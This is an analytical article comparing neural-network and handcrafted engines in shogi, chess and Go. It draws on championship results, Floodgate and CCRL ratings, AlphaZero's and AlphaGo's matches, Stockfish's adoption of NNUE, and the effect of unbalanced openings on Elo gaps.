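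A large-network engine runs on a graphics card and examines far fewer positions than an NNUE engine, but evaluates each one more accurately. Shiba and Noda report the common view that the large networks are stronger in the opening and the alpha-beta engines in the endgame. This is plausible because an opening rarely contains a forced line that a fast search could follow to a clear result, while a shogi endgame often depends on a long sequence of checks.

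At the championship of May 2021, an entry called dlshogi GCT finished 14th of 30 in the second preliminary round, with 4½ points from nine games. In the same round was YaneuraOu, which Isozaki had entered that year as a large-network engine on a rented Amazon server. He had worked to make it search faster than dlshogi. It won its first four games and had a winning position in the fifth when it lost on time. Takizawa quotes Isozaki as explaining that the program had apparently filled all 1.1 terabytes of the server's memory and stopped responding. It did not win another game and missed the final. Results by engine name can mislead, since the YaneuraOu that won in 2019 used a different kind of evaluation and ran on a different kind of chip from the 2021 entry.

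A year later dlshogi was world champion. The top places come from Takizawa (2024), in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)*.

| Year | Winner | Winner's evaluation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Elmo | Three-piece tables | Ponanza Chainer | Gikou |
| 2018 | Hefeweizen | Three-piece tables (probably) | PAL | Apery |
| 2019 | YaneuraOu | NNUE | Kristallweizen | Tanu-king |
| 2020 (online) | Suisho | NNUE | Hefeweizen-2020 | Elmo |
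| 2021 | Elmo | Not reported | PAL | Ryfamate |
| 2022 | dlshogi with HEROZ | Large policy-value network | Niban Shibori | YaneuraOu |
| 2023 | dlshogi with HEROZ | Large policy-value network | YaneuraOu | W@nderER |
| 2024 | Hey, you wanna be a CSA member? | NNUE | dlshogi with HEROZ | Toyoko Shogi |

These results do not show a lasting advantage for either design, and they could hardly do so when each engine plays only seven games in the final. By the rough formula for error bars, seven games measure an engine's strength to within about 260 points either way at best. The Computer Shogi Association, which runs the event, also places no limit on hardware, so a title reflects both the engine and the computer its team could pay for.

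The 2024 championship gives the most direct comparison. The winner used NNUE, and its team included Hisayori Noda, who had ported NNUE to Stockfish in 2020. The engine beat dlshogi in the second preliminary round but lost to it in the final, where dlshogi claimed victory under the entering-king rule after 255 moves. Both finished the final with 5½ points out of seven, and the NNUE engine took the title on a tie-break. dlshogi had reached the final only because a team that finished above it could not attend on the last day.

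### AobaZero and the Floodgate ratings

AobaZero is an open project that repeats the AlphaZero method for shogi. In the 2021 championship it finished 12th in the first preliminary round, with five wins and three losses. It tied with the last qualifier on points and every tie-break, but went out because it had placed lower in 2019. In 2024 it came 12th of 28 in the second preliminary round, with five points out of nine, and drew with Suisho.

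AobaZero looks much weaker on Floodgate, a server at the University of Tokyo that pairs shogi programs every half hour and rates them from the results. In late June 2026, a test version of Suisho 11 was rated 4319 and an AobaZero entry was rated 3414. The 905-point gap is more than twice AlphaZero's lead over Elmo.

Most of that 905-point gap probably comes from a limit on AobaZero's search. The entry's full name is AobaZero_w4728_n_p800, which appears to mean version 4728 of the network's weights with 800 playouts, or simulations, per move. In the 2017 match against Elmo, AlphaZero examined about 2.4 million positions per move, or 3,000 times as many. DeepMind's later tests suggest that AlphaZero lost about 65 rating points each time its thinking time was halved. A factor of 3,000 is between eleven and twelve halvings, or about 750 points at that rate. This estimate extrapolates far beyond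 the hundredfold range that DeepMind tested, and AobaZero may respond differently to extra time.

AobaZero's draw with Suisho in 2024 also suggests a smaller gap, since a player 905 points weaker scores about half a point in every 93 games. One draw can be luck, and both programs have changed since, but AobaZero was probably much closer to Suisho when it had a full machine and used all its time.

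Suisho's rating also depends heavily on its hardware. Owners of Floodgate entries choose their own computers, and many include the hardware details in the entry's name. In *62KIN Suisho11 4c+5aa622c*, for example, "4c" seems to mean a four-core processor.

| Floodgate entry, June and July 2026 | What the name suggests | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Suisho11beta_v922dev_pet1204_16T | Suisho 11 beta, 16 threads | 4319 |
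| Suisho11_v940dev_peta1115_8T | Suisho 11, 8 threads | 4170 |
| AobaNNUE_N150 | An NNUE engine on an Intel N150, a low-power chip | 3972 |
| 62KIN_Suisho11_4c | Suisho 11, 4 cores | 3891 |
| suisho11b_raspi4_nobook | Suisho 11 beta on a Raspberry Pi 4, no opening book | 3731 |
| AobaZero_w4728_n_p800 | AobaZero, 800 playouts per move | 3414 |

The ratings of the four Suisho entries span 588 points, almost two thirds of the gap between the top Suisho entry and AobaZero. Hardware is probably the main reason for this spread, although the programs are not identical and the one on the Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, plays without an opening book. A tester comparing the two methods would have to run AobaZero on a good graphics card with no limit on playouts, and then decide which processor would be a fair match for that card.

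The head-to-head games are also weak evidence for a gap as large as 905 points. Suisho's 16-thread entry won all 18 of its games against AobaZero. An engine that scores 85%, a lead of only 300 points, would win 18 games in a row about once in twenty attempts. The direct results therefore rule out a small gap but cannot distinguish 400 points from 900. The rest of the estimate comes from indirect comparisons through other opponents.

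Direct results between the strongest entries can contradict the ratings. The same Suisho entry had lost eight of its 14 games against one called Sora_Ginko, although its rating was 88 points higher. Luck could easily explain this result over so few games. Suisho's rating also partly reflects its wins over much weaker programs, including the 18 against AobaZero.

Suisho's rating of 4319 on Floodgate in 2026 is not comparable with Dolphin's 4393 on Qhapaq's list in 2020, because the two lists have different anchors, opponents and hardware. The lower rating in 2026 therefore does not show that the best shogi engines became weaker over those six years.

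AobaZero is a useful reference point on Floodgate because its limit of 800 playouts keeps its strength the same on any computer fast enough to finish in time. Its rating was 3414 in late June and 3416 in late July, even though its owner had switched to newer weights.

### The 2026 championship and the advantage of moving first

The 36th World Computer Shogi Championship took place in Kawasaki in May 2026, with 55 programs. The winner was a first-time entrant by Yuhei Omori, an engineer at HEROZ, whose name was part of dlshogi's in the years dlshogi won. Omori's program tied with Ryfamate on five points out of seven and won on a tie-break, as the 2024 champion had. The Asahi Shimbun's *AI programmes dashing hopes of second move shogi players* calls the program Hisui, while AI News NQ Analysis' *HEROZ Shogi AI 'Hyocho' Wins 36th World Computer Shogi Championship* (2026) calls it Hyocho and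 puts dlshogi third. Neither article describes how the program evaluates positions, so its win cannot be credited to NNUE or to the large networks.

The first player won 83.9% of the time in that final, according to the Asahi. If the engines were evenly matched, the first move was worth about 290 rating points. The final had only 28 games, so the true figure could be from about 120 to 450. Even 120 points would be a large change from earlier finals. In Takizawa's records, the first player won 49% of decisive games in the finals of the five championships up to 2014, and 58% in those of the five up to 2024.

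In a seven-game final, each engine moves first three or four times. At these rates, moving first four times instead of three adds about two thirds of a point on average, more than the margin that decided the 2026 title.

A large first-move advantage also makes rating gaps look smaller. If one engine is 100 points stronger than another and moving first adds 290 points, the stronger engine leads by 390 points when it moves first and scores about 90%. When it moves second, it trails by 190 points and scores about 25%. Over a match in which it moves first in half the games, it scores just under 58%, which the Elo formula converts to a gap of 54 points. Almost half of the difference disappears unless the rating program accounts for who moved first. A small gap between an NNUE engine and a large network in 2026 may therefore partly reflect how often each wins when moving first.

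The imbalance persisted into the autumn. In November, Morooka (2026) reported in *将棋AIが強くなりすぎて、コンピュータ将棋大会は「ハンデ付きでも先手が勝率80％」に* that the first player was winning 80% of games at a computer shogi tournament even with a handicap, and that this was making such tournaments hard to run.

### What "neural against handcrafted" still compares

The distinction between neural and handcrafted engines was never quite accurate in shogi, and since 2019 the leading alpha-beta engines have also used neural networks. In a match between Suisho and dlshogi, Suisho uses a small network and a very fast search on an ordinary processor, while dlshogi uses a large network and a selective search on a graphics card.

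The result depends on how powerful a processor and graphics card each side gets. The organisers of Denryu-sen, an online tournament that began in 2020, have held an event on uniform hardware since 2022. The Shogi Denō Tournament had also used uniform hardware, so a weaker computer does not explain Elmo's poor showing there in November 2017. Uniform hardware removes the advantage of richer teams, but it cannot make the two designs equal, because someone still has to choose the processor and graphics card, and a better graphics card helps only the design that uses one.

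The training of the two kinds of engine has become mixed too. Programmers used to train an NNUE network on positions from games between alpha-beta engines, with the score that the engine's own search had given to each position. Shiba and Noda describe a newer method, known as knowledge distillation:

1. Alpha-beta engines play one another and save the positions.
2. A large network of dlshogi's type estimates the chance of winning in each position.
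3. The programmer converts these estimates into ordinary evaluation scores.
4. The new scores replace the old ones in the training data.
5. The NNUE network learns from the corrected data.

The small network learns to imitate the large one, and the engine keeps its fast search. The large network needs a graphics card only during training, when its slowness does little harm. When an engine trained this way beats dlshogi, its win is evidence for fast search on an ordinary processor, but part of its evaluation came from a network like dlshogi's.

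Opening books also make the engines harder to compare. Programmers now build them largely from engines' own games and correct them automatically, removing lines that turn out badly and extending those that do well. Such a book can make up for inaccurate evaluation in the opening, where alpha-beta engines are supposed to be weaker. *異種AIが更新する思考データベースを用いた将棋における性能改善法*, a technical report published by the Information Processing Society of Japan in February 2026, goes further and presents a method for improving a shogi engine through a shared database of search results that different kinds of engines update.

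## Chess: Stockfish, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero

AlphaZero learned chess by the same method as shogi, but its lead over the older engines was much smaller in chess. It led the shogi engine Elmo by about 400 rating points in both of their matches, while it led Stockfish 8 by about 100 points in 2017 and 52 in 2018. Strong chess engines draw most games from the normal starting position, which limits how large a rating gap can be. Testers have since started using lopsided starting positions, which produce fewer draws and larger gaps between the same engines.

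### AlphaZero's matches with Stockfish 8

The first match had the same time limit, hardware and hash memory as the 2017 match with Elmo. Silver and colleagues report 28 wins for AlphaZero, 72 draws and no losses. That is a score of 64%:

D = 400 · log₁₀(0.64 / 0.36) = 100 points

The 95% interval runs from about 68 to 134 points.

Of AlphaZero's 28 wins, 25 came with White. It scored 75% with White, a rating gap of 191 points, and 53% with Black, a gap of 21. ChessBase found this imbalance very unusual. It also looked at the matches that began from popular human openings, with 50 games for each colour. AlphaZero lost some of these games with Black, including seven in the Kan variation of the Sicilian Defence, where it won three and drew 40. Its unbeaten record therefore covers only the games from the normal starting position.

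Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, thought the result had little meaning. Pineta's *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)* reproduces his statement from Chess.com. In it, he too objected to the fixed minute per move. He added that the Stockfish version was a year old and that nobody had properly tested Stockfish with so many threads.

Memory was also a complaint in chess. In the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, one poster estimated that Stockfish would fill its hash table in under two seconds, and suggested 32 or 64 GB. Another asked whether anyone had measured a benefit from more memory, and how much AlphaZero would have gained from an opening book and flexible thinking time. Both engines played under restrictions, so the objections do not show how many points Stockfish lost.

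DeepMind played the second match in early 2018, with the same longer time control and larger hash memory as in the second match with Elmo. Pete (2018) reports in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that Stockfish could also use precalculated endgame tables. According to chess24, Stockfish had the same configuration as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC). AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, a score of 57.45%. This corresponds to a rating gap of 52 points, with an interval from 44 to 60.

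The two intervals do not overlap, so luck is unlikely to explain why the gap halved. Stockfish had better settings in 2018, but both engines also had more time to avoid mistakes, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. The results don't show how much each change contributed.

Silver and colleagues also tested AlphaZero against the newest development version of Stockfish, dated 13 January 2018. The results were almost identical to those against Stockfish 8, which largely answers the complaint that AlphaZero had faced an old version. In another match, Stockfish used a strong opening book called Cerebellum. AlphaZero had to vary its opening moves at random to avoid repeating games, and it lost some games as a result. Stockfish won a substantial number of games with White, but AlphaZero still won the match.

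### Why the gap was smaller than in shogi

If an engine draws a fraction d of its games and wins all the others, it scores 1 − d/2. The largest gap it can reach is therefore

D_max = 400 · log₁₀((2 − d) / d)

With 72% draws, the rating gap can be at most 100 points, and AlphaZero reached that limit because it lost no games. With 83.9% draws, the limit is 56 points, and AlphaZero reached 52. In the first shogi match, only 2% of the games were draws, which would have allowed a gap of almost 800 points.

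Excluding draws reverses the comparison between chess and shogi, making AlphaZero's advantage look larger in chess. AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish and lost 6, or about 26 wins for each loss. In its first match against the shogi engine Elmo, it won 90 and lost 8, or about 11 wins for each loss. But excluding draws exaggerates AlphaZero's superiority in chess, because a stronger version would have won some of the drawn games.

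Draws become more common as both players improve. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, as Silver and colleagues note. If so, an engine can win only when its opponent makes a mistake that turns a drawn position into a lost one. An opponent can make many smaller mistakes without making one that large, so even a perfect player might be rated only a few dozen points higher.

Stockfish 8 may also have been closer to perfect play than Elmo was. AlphaZero needed 300,000 training steps to overtake Stockfish at one second per move, but only 110,000 to overtake Elmo. Chess programmers had a head start. Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997, while shogi engines did not beat human champions until shortly before AlphaZero appeared.

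The games with unequal thinking time help separate these explanations, because they show how large a handicap AlphaZero needed before it lost its lead. In chess, it was still ahead when Stockfish had ten times as long, but fell behind at thirty times. In shogi, it was nearly level when its opponent had a hundred times as long. The chess handicap amounts to between 3.3 and 4.9 halvings of AlphaZero's time, and the shogi handicap to about 6.6. The shogi lead was therefore up to twice as large as the chess lead when measured in halvings, compared with almost eight times as large in Elo points.

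Draws therefore probably account for most of the difference in Elo points, and the strength of the two opponents accounts for a smaller part. The calculation is rough because halving AlphaZero's time may weaken it more in one game than in the other.

In January 2020, the Stockfish team announced that version 11 was 150 points stronger than Stockfish 8, the version that had lost to AlphaZero. People had still chosen all the features in version 11's evaluation.

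### Leela Chess Zero before NNUE

DeepMind did not release AlphaZero, so volunteers built an open-source engine with the same method. Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, led the launch of Leela Chess Zero, usually called Leela or Lc0, in early 2018. Volunteers ran its self-play games on their computers. Within about a year, Leela reached its first TCEC superfinal, a 100-game match between the season's two best engines. Stockfish won by one point, with ten wins, nine losses and 81 draws.

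Leela won a Chess.com Computer Chess Championship in 2019. Pete reports in *Stockfish Strikes Back, Tops Lc0 In Computer Chess Championship* that Stockfish won the next one by 82.5 points to 81, although Leela won four of their direct games and lost three. Stockfish won the title because it scored better against the other two finalists.

Leela beat Stockfish by 106 points to 94 over 200 games in the final of the 2020 event. Doggers, in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*, counts only 26 games with a winner, so Leela must have won 19 and lost 7. The rating gap was 21 Elo, with an interval from about 4 to 38. Leela also won TCEC season 17, but *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* records that Stockfish won the rematch by 53.5 to 46.5, a gap of 24 Elo in Stockfish's favor. By mid-2020, the handcrafted Stockfish and the best open engine of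 AlphaZero's type were about level on championship hardware.

Stockfish may also have caught AlphaZero by then, but the rating gaps can't confirm this because they were measured under different conditions. Stockfish 11 was 150 points ahead of Stockfish 8 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which use short games. AlphaZero was 52 points ahead of Stockfish 8 in very long games, 84% of which were draws. Subtracting the two gaps would put Stockfish 11 about 100 points ahead of AlphaZero, but its 150-point lead over Stockfish 8 might shrink to 50 under DeepMind's conditions, about the same as AlphaZero's.

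The results against Leela are better evidence, although nobody outside DeepMind could check whether Leela was as strong as AlphaZero. These results suggest that AlphaZero's lead in chess lasted roughly two years, about as long as in shogi. In chess, Stockfish seems to have caught up before it adopted a neural network.

### What NNUE added to Stockfish

Stockfish's developers announced on 25 July 2020 that they would adopt NNUE, the small neural network first used in shogi. Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that the NNUE version searches more than 50 million positions a second, about half as many as the handcrafted version and 500 times as many as Leela.

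Early evidence that NNUE improved Stockfish was mixed. In a 600-game Chess.com tournament, Leela finished first, Stockfish with NNUE second and Stockfish 11 third, but only a few rating points separated first from last. Less than a month after the merger, Stockfish's testing system measured a gain of more than 100 points over Stockfish 11, which Copeland equates with about two years of ordinary progress. The network had improved between the two tests, which may also have used different openings and time limits.

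In *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, Doggers put Stockfish 12's gain over version 11 at about 130 Elo points, which corresponds to a score of 68%.

This is the cleanest chess comparison of a neural evaluation with a handcrafted one. Both versions used alpha-beta search on ordinary processors, whereas differences in search and hardware complicate AlphaZero's matches. The gain also accounts for the network's slower speed.

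The 130 points include more than the network's contribution. The Stockfish team's release notes attribute the improvement to NNUE "and associated tuning of the engine as a whole". An alpha-beta engine uses its evaluation to decide which branches to drop and which to search less deeply, so changing the evaluation means retuning the thresholds for those decisions. Stockfish 12 also included about eight months of other improvements since version 11.

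The gap between the two evaluations later grew. According to Stockfish's documentation, the handcrafted evaluation was about 250 rating points behind when the developers removed it in August 2023. At that gap, the version with the network would score 81% against the handcrafted one. Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without the handcrafted evaluation.

The 250-point figure probably overstates the long-term advantage of the neural evaluation. By 2023 the developers had spent three years tuning the search to the network and had little reason to improve the handcrafted features. The old evaluation would probably have trailed by less if it had received three years of similar work, including a search tuned to it. The first figure, about 100 points, probably understates the advantage, because the network was new and its training had only begun to improve. The long-term advantage therefore probably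 lies between the two figures.

Stockfish with a handcrafted evaluation can still beat many current engines. In August 2026, a hobbyist ran this version of Stockfish 13 against 50 opponents in very fast games. It scored 59.6% over 2,000 games, according to *Stockfish Family Gauntlet Series*, which corresponds to a lead of 68 rating points over the field. The strongest modern opponents clearly outplayed it.

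### Unbalanced openings

By 2020 two good chess engines could play dozens of games from normal openings without either winning one. Testers now often start games from positions where White already has a clear advantage. Each pair of engines plays every opening twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits overall.

If White's opening advantage is too small, both games in a pair end in draws, and if it is too large, White wins both, so either way the engines score one point each. A pair reveals a difference when the stronger engine wins with White and draws with Black. The best test openings are therefore near the border between drawn and won positions, where a small difference in skill can change the result.

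To find that border, Pohl (2020), in *Unbalanced Human Openings released*, ran tournaments of 1,500 games between Stockfish 8, 9, 10 and 11. Each tournament used openings that the chess engine Komodo scored within a narrow range, and the ranges went from half a pawn in White's favour up to about 1.2 pawns. Openings worth 0.80 to 0.89 pawns spread the ratings most, with about half the games drawn. Kaufman, who worked on Komodo, had expected the border to be around 0.70. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess now advises testers to choose a smaller advantage if fewer than 45% of games are draws.

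Even so, some widely used openings are too lopsided. In *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, a discussion on Stockfish's development site, a tester describes a match between two copies of Stockfish, one of which searched twice as many positions. That copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122, a rating gap of 105 points. But in about a quarter of the 500 openings, the weaker copy won when it had the favourable side. Those openings are of little use for testing an ordinary improvement, which is usually worth two points at most.

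Championships also use such openings. The African Chess Confederation, reporting on TCEC season 23, wrote that heavily biased openings had been needed for several years to separate the leading engines. That season's superfinal began with an opening so bad for Black that both engines won with White. In *Balanced opening lines or advantageous opening lines?*, one forum poster notes that Chess.com's championship had adopted Pohl's openings, and doubts that the resulting gaps are real Elo differences.

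AlphaZero scored 57.45% against Stockfish 8 in 2018, and Stockfish scored 57.5% against Leela in the 2025 TCEC superfinal. Both scores convert to a gap of 52 rating points, but the matches were very different. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6, while Stockfish won 36 and lost 21. Many of Leela's 21 wins probably came from openings that favoured it from the start.

The scoring method can change the gap even when the games stay the same. Stefan Pohl Computer Chess' *Lc0 or other GPU-Neural Nets versus Stockfish 15.1 testing* covers 25 versions of Leela that each played 1,000 games against the same Stockfish. White won 12,531 of the 25,000 games and Black won 93. The best Leela versions finished 14 points behind Stockfish and the weakest 133 points behind. When Pohl counted each pair of games as a single result, the gaps became 27 and 315 points.

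The gaps roughly double because each pair of games counts as one result. If Black never wins, the better engine in a pair can score at most 1½ points out of 2, or 75%. Counting the pair as one win raises this to 100%, so each engine's distance from 50% doubles. The weakest Leela scored 31.9% by games and 14.2% by pairs, close to the 13.8% this rule predicts.

Scoring by pairs is still useful, because it removes the variation caused by who had White. Counting single games put one of the two best Leela versions 14 points behind Stockfish with an error margin of 15, which left it unclear whether this Leela was weaker. Counting pairs increased the gap to 27 points and the error margin only to 21, enough to show that this Leela was weaker.

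A rating list is hard to interpret if its testers use different openings. In *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* (2021), Kaufman warned that a leading engine would be rated much higher if a larger share of its games began from unbalanced positions. The rating program matters too. According to a poster in *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls*, BayesElo puts the top engines much closer together than Ordo, another popular program. In the thread's example of ratings from more balanced openings, Stockfish 17.1 led Torch, Chess.com's engine, by only 14 points, and about three quarters of the two engines' games against all opponents were draws.

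### Stockfish against Leela since 2020

Stockfish has won every TCEC season since the 18th, usually with Leela as runner-up. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* gives the game counts below, and the Elo formula converts them to rating gaps.

| TCEC season | End of season | Stockfish wins | Draws | Leela wins | Stockfish's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
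| 14 | February 2019 | 10 | 81 | 9 | 3 |
| 18 | July 2020 | 23 | 61 | 16 | 24 |
| 19 | October 2020 | 18 | 73 | 9 | 31 |
| 20 | February 2021 | 14 | 78 | 8 | 21 |
| 21 | August 2021 | 19 | 74 | 7 | 42 |
| 23 | November 2022 | 27 | 63 | 10 | 60 |
| 24 | April 2023 | 20 | 64 | 16 | 14 |
| 25 | October 2023 | 27 | 50 | 23 | 14 |
| 26 | June 2024 | 31 | 52 | 17 | 49 |
| 27 | January 2025 | 35 | 47 | 18 | 60 |
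| 28 | September 2025 | 36 | 43 | 21 | 52 |

The TCEC Season 19 superfinal was the first in which Stockfish used NNUE. Sadler writes in *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* that the score was level as late as game 51. Stockfish pulled ahead when the openings became more unbalanced, because it won more often from good positions than Leela did. A match with only the milder openings might have ended almost level.

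The lead seems to have grown since 2019, but the share of draws fell from 81% to 43% over the same period, and fewer draws allow larger gaps. Chance also accounts for much of the movement from season to season. If the games were independent, the interval for season 28 would run from 2 to about 106 points. The true interval is somewhat narrower, because the engines played each opening with both colours. In game 43 of that match, Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a software fault, as My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) reports. A draw in that game would have reduced the lead from 52 points to 49.

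Leela improved during these years, but Stockfish kept its lead at TCEC because it was improving too. In Pohl's tests against Stockfish 15.1, Leela's network from season 18 finished 133 points behind, while the best networks of 2023 and 2024 finished 14 behind. Since the opponent stayed the same, the difference of about 120 points measures Leela's progress with these openings. Pohl gave Stockfish half as much thinking time as Leela to imitate the balance of hardware at TCEC, so equal time would have left Leela further behind.

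### The standing in 2026

Reckless, a newer alpha-beta engine with a small neural network, took Leela's usual place in the superfinal of TCEC season 29, which ended in April 2026. Stockfish beat Reckless 59 to 41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. That is a gap of 63 rating points, slightly more than Stockfish's lead over Leela the season before. Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the earlier league stage, but a poster in *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) points out that they played few games there.

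Rating lists show the leading engines much closer together. CCRL is a volunteer group that rates chess engines. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives results for two kinds of chess with shuffled starting positions. In Fischer Random chess, both sides begin with the same random arrangement of pieces behind the pawns. In Chess324, the kings and rooks keep their normal squares, and each side has its own arrangement of the other pieces.

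| Engine | Fischer Random | Chess324 |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 ± 8 | 3822 ± 5 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 ± 9 | 3829 ± 5 |
| Torch v4 (v4d in Chess324) | 4081 ± 8 | 3805 ± 5 |
| Leela 0.32.1 | 4080 ± 21 | Not listed |
| pawnocchio 2.0.1 | 4080 ± 11 | 3802 ± 5 |
| PlentyChess 8.0.0 | 4076 ± 12 | 3809 ± 5 |

Only 25 points separate the top six engines in Fischer Random. Leela trails Stockfish 18 by 13 points, well within its error margin, even though it ran on an inexpensive graphics card, the RTX 5050. Reckless is slightly ahead of Stockfish on one list and slightly behind it on the other. These results are consistent with Stockfish's 63-point win at TCEC, which involved later versions, faster hardware and openings chosen to produce decisive games.

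As in shogi, absolute ratings are not comparable between lists. Stockfish 18 is rated 4093 in one CCRL table and 3829 in the other, and *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) quotes 3692 for it in ordinary chess.

*Stockfish 18 vs Leela*, an online archive by RamaChess, has a larger sample of games between the two engines and attributes them to Chess.com's championship. Stockfish won 262 games, drew 606 and lost 100, for a score of 58.4%. The rating gap was 59 points, with an interval from about 46 to 72.

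TCEC's results are a useful check because the totals for each event are on record. Besides its 52-point lead in season 28, Stockfish led Leela by 28 rating points in a 50-game Fischer Random match in autumn 2025 and by 64 in a 22-game cup match in January 2026. Pooling the three gives a lead of 47 points. This makes the archive's figure plausible, but that figure is a third party's count for a different championship, and TCEC's results cannot confirm it. The archive also has a higher share of draws, 63% against 43% in season 28, so its openings were probably less lopsided.

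Leela can finish ahead of Stockfish when both face a wider field. Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7* reports that Leela won nine of its eleven short matches and finished a point ahead of Stockfish 17. The two engines drew their own match, but Stockfish dropped points against weaker opponents.

Stockfish 19 came out on the same day as the September rating lists, and CCRL was only beginning to test it. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 points over version 18, which had gained up to 46 over version 17. The developers trained Stockfish's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. As in shogi, the small, fast network now learns part of its evaluation from a large one.

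## Go: a large gap that older engines never closed

In shogi and chess, engines with alpha-beta search caught up with AlphaZero in about two years, but the only Go programs that have matched AlphaGo also use large neural networks. The best Go programs of 2015 played like strong amateurs, and AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against them.

### Go programs before AlphaGo

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A chess evaluation can start by counting the pieces, but Go stones are all alike, so a Go evaluation has to judge which groups will survive. That can depend on stones on the far side of the board.

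Programmers tried having machines learn the weights, as they did in shogi. RLGO had a weight for every possible pattern of stones on a 3×3 square, learned the weights from self-play, and evaluated a position by adding up the weights of the patterns in it. NeuroGo used a neural network designed around connected groups and territory. Both reached only a weak amateur level, according to *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero.

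Alpha-beta search could not make up for the weak evaluation. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess. With perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search examines roughly b^(d/2) positions to look d moves ahead, where b is the number of legal moves per position. At 60 million positions a second, it can look about 12 moves ahead in one minute in chess but only 8 in Go, and a fight between large groups can take far more moves than that to resolve.

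Monte Carlo tree search worked much better because it needed no evaluation function. The program judged a position by its share of wins in thousands of semi-random playouts. Human knowledge went into the choice of moves instead. Small patterns around the last move made the playouts less random, and other hand-chosen features steered the tree search. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, estimated the strength of such patterns from expert games by treating each move played as a win for its pattern over the patterns of the other available moves. These Go programs were therefore handcrafted in a different sense from Stockfish 8, where people chose the features for scoring positions.

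Older Go engines were usually tested in handicap games, in which the weaker side starts with extra stones on the board. Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya in 2012 with handicaps of five and four stones. Crazy Stone beat another professional, Yoshio Ishida, with four stones in 2013. A year later it played a match without a handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a 6-dan amateur. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* records that Crazy Stone won the first game by 1½ points but lost the match. Plaat recalls that progress had stalled for years and that experts thought professional strength was at least a decade away.

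### AlphaGo against the older programs

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search but used neural networks to guide it. Its policy network learned from about 30 million positions in human games and predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The pattern-based policy for its playouts managed 24%, but needed only 2 microseconds per move where the network needed 3 milliseconds. A second network, the value network, estimated who would win. AlphaGo combined this estimate, v, with the result of a playout, z:

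V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z

The best setting was λ = ½, so AlphaGo relied partly on playouts with hand-chosen patterns. But with λ = 0, which removes the playouts, it was still stronger than every other Go program.

For the main test, Silver and colleagues gave each program five seconds per move. AlphaGo's opponents were Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GnuGo, an older program without Monte Carlo tree search. Because AlphaGo lost only one of 495 games, they also tested it against opponents given four handicap stones. AlphaGo won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi.

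The handicap games provide a rough check on the published gap of 961 points between AlphaGo and Crazy Stone. Under the rules of the test, four stones were worth three free moves. Among amateurs, one free move roughly offsets one rank, which the AlphaGo paper equates with 230 points, so three free moves are worth 690. AlphaGo's 77% score adds 210, for a total of 900. The agreement may be partly luck, since a free move is worth more rating points between strong players than between weak ones.

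Hardware probably explains little of the gap. AlphaGo's single-machine version used eight graphics processors. The version that ran on many machines used 176, or 22 times as many, and won 77% of its games against the smaller version, a gain of only 210 rating points. After further training by self-play, the policy network without any search won 85% of its games against Pachi, a lead of 301 points, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations for every move.

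### The ratings of AlphaGo Lee, Master and Zero

DeepMind continued to improve AlphaGo for two years after the program beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against leading professionals in January 2017 without losing any. AlphaGo Zero learned entirely from self-play.

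The table gives the ratings from the AlphaGo Zero paper. Crazy Stone's rating is approximate and comes from a chart by Google DeepMind (2017). The last two columns compare each program with the one in the row above.

| Program | Hardware | Rating | Lead | Score the lead predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | One computer | About 1,900 | | |
| AlphaGo Fan | 176 graphics processors | 3,144 | About 1,240 | 99.9% |
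| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 595 | 96.8% |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 1,119 | 99.8% |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 327 | 86.8% |

AlphaGo Zero's rating is almost 3,300 points above Crazy Stone's. Taken literally, that gap means Crazy Stone would win about one game in 160 million. Nobody can test that directly, so the gap has to be estimated by adding up smaller gaps between programs that sometimes beat each other.

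A perfect score gives only a lower bound on the rating gap. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. If its chance of winning each game is p, its chance of winning 100 in a row is p^100, which is about 5% when p is 97%. The match therefore shows a lead of at least about 600 points. Establishing the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero in the same way would have required more than 12,000 wins without a loss.

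AlphaGo Master was strong enough to be a useful intermediate opponent. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89 to 11 in a separate match with two hours per player. That score implies a gap of 363 points, close to the 327 in the table. The 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master is much less certain, because a lead that large predicts fewer than one loss per 600 games and the tournament had no program rated between the two.

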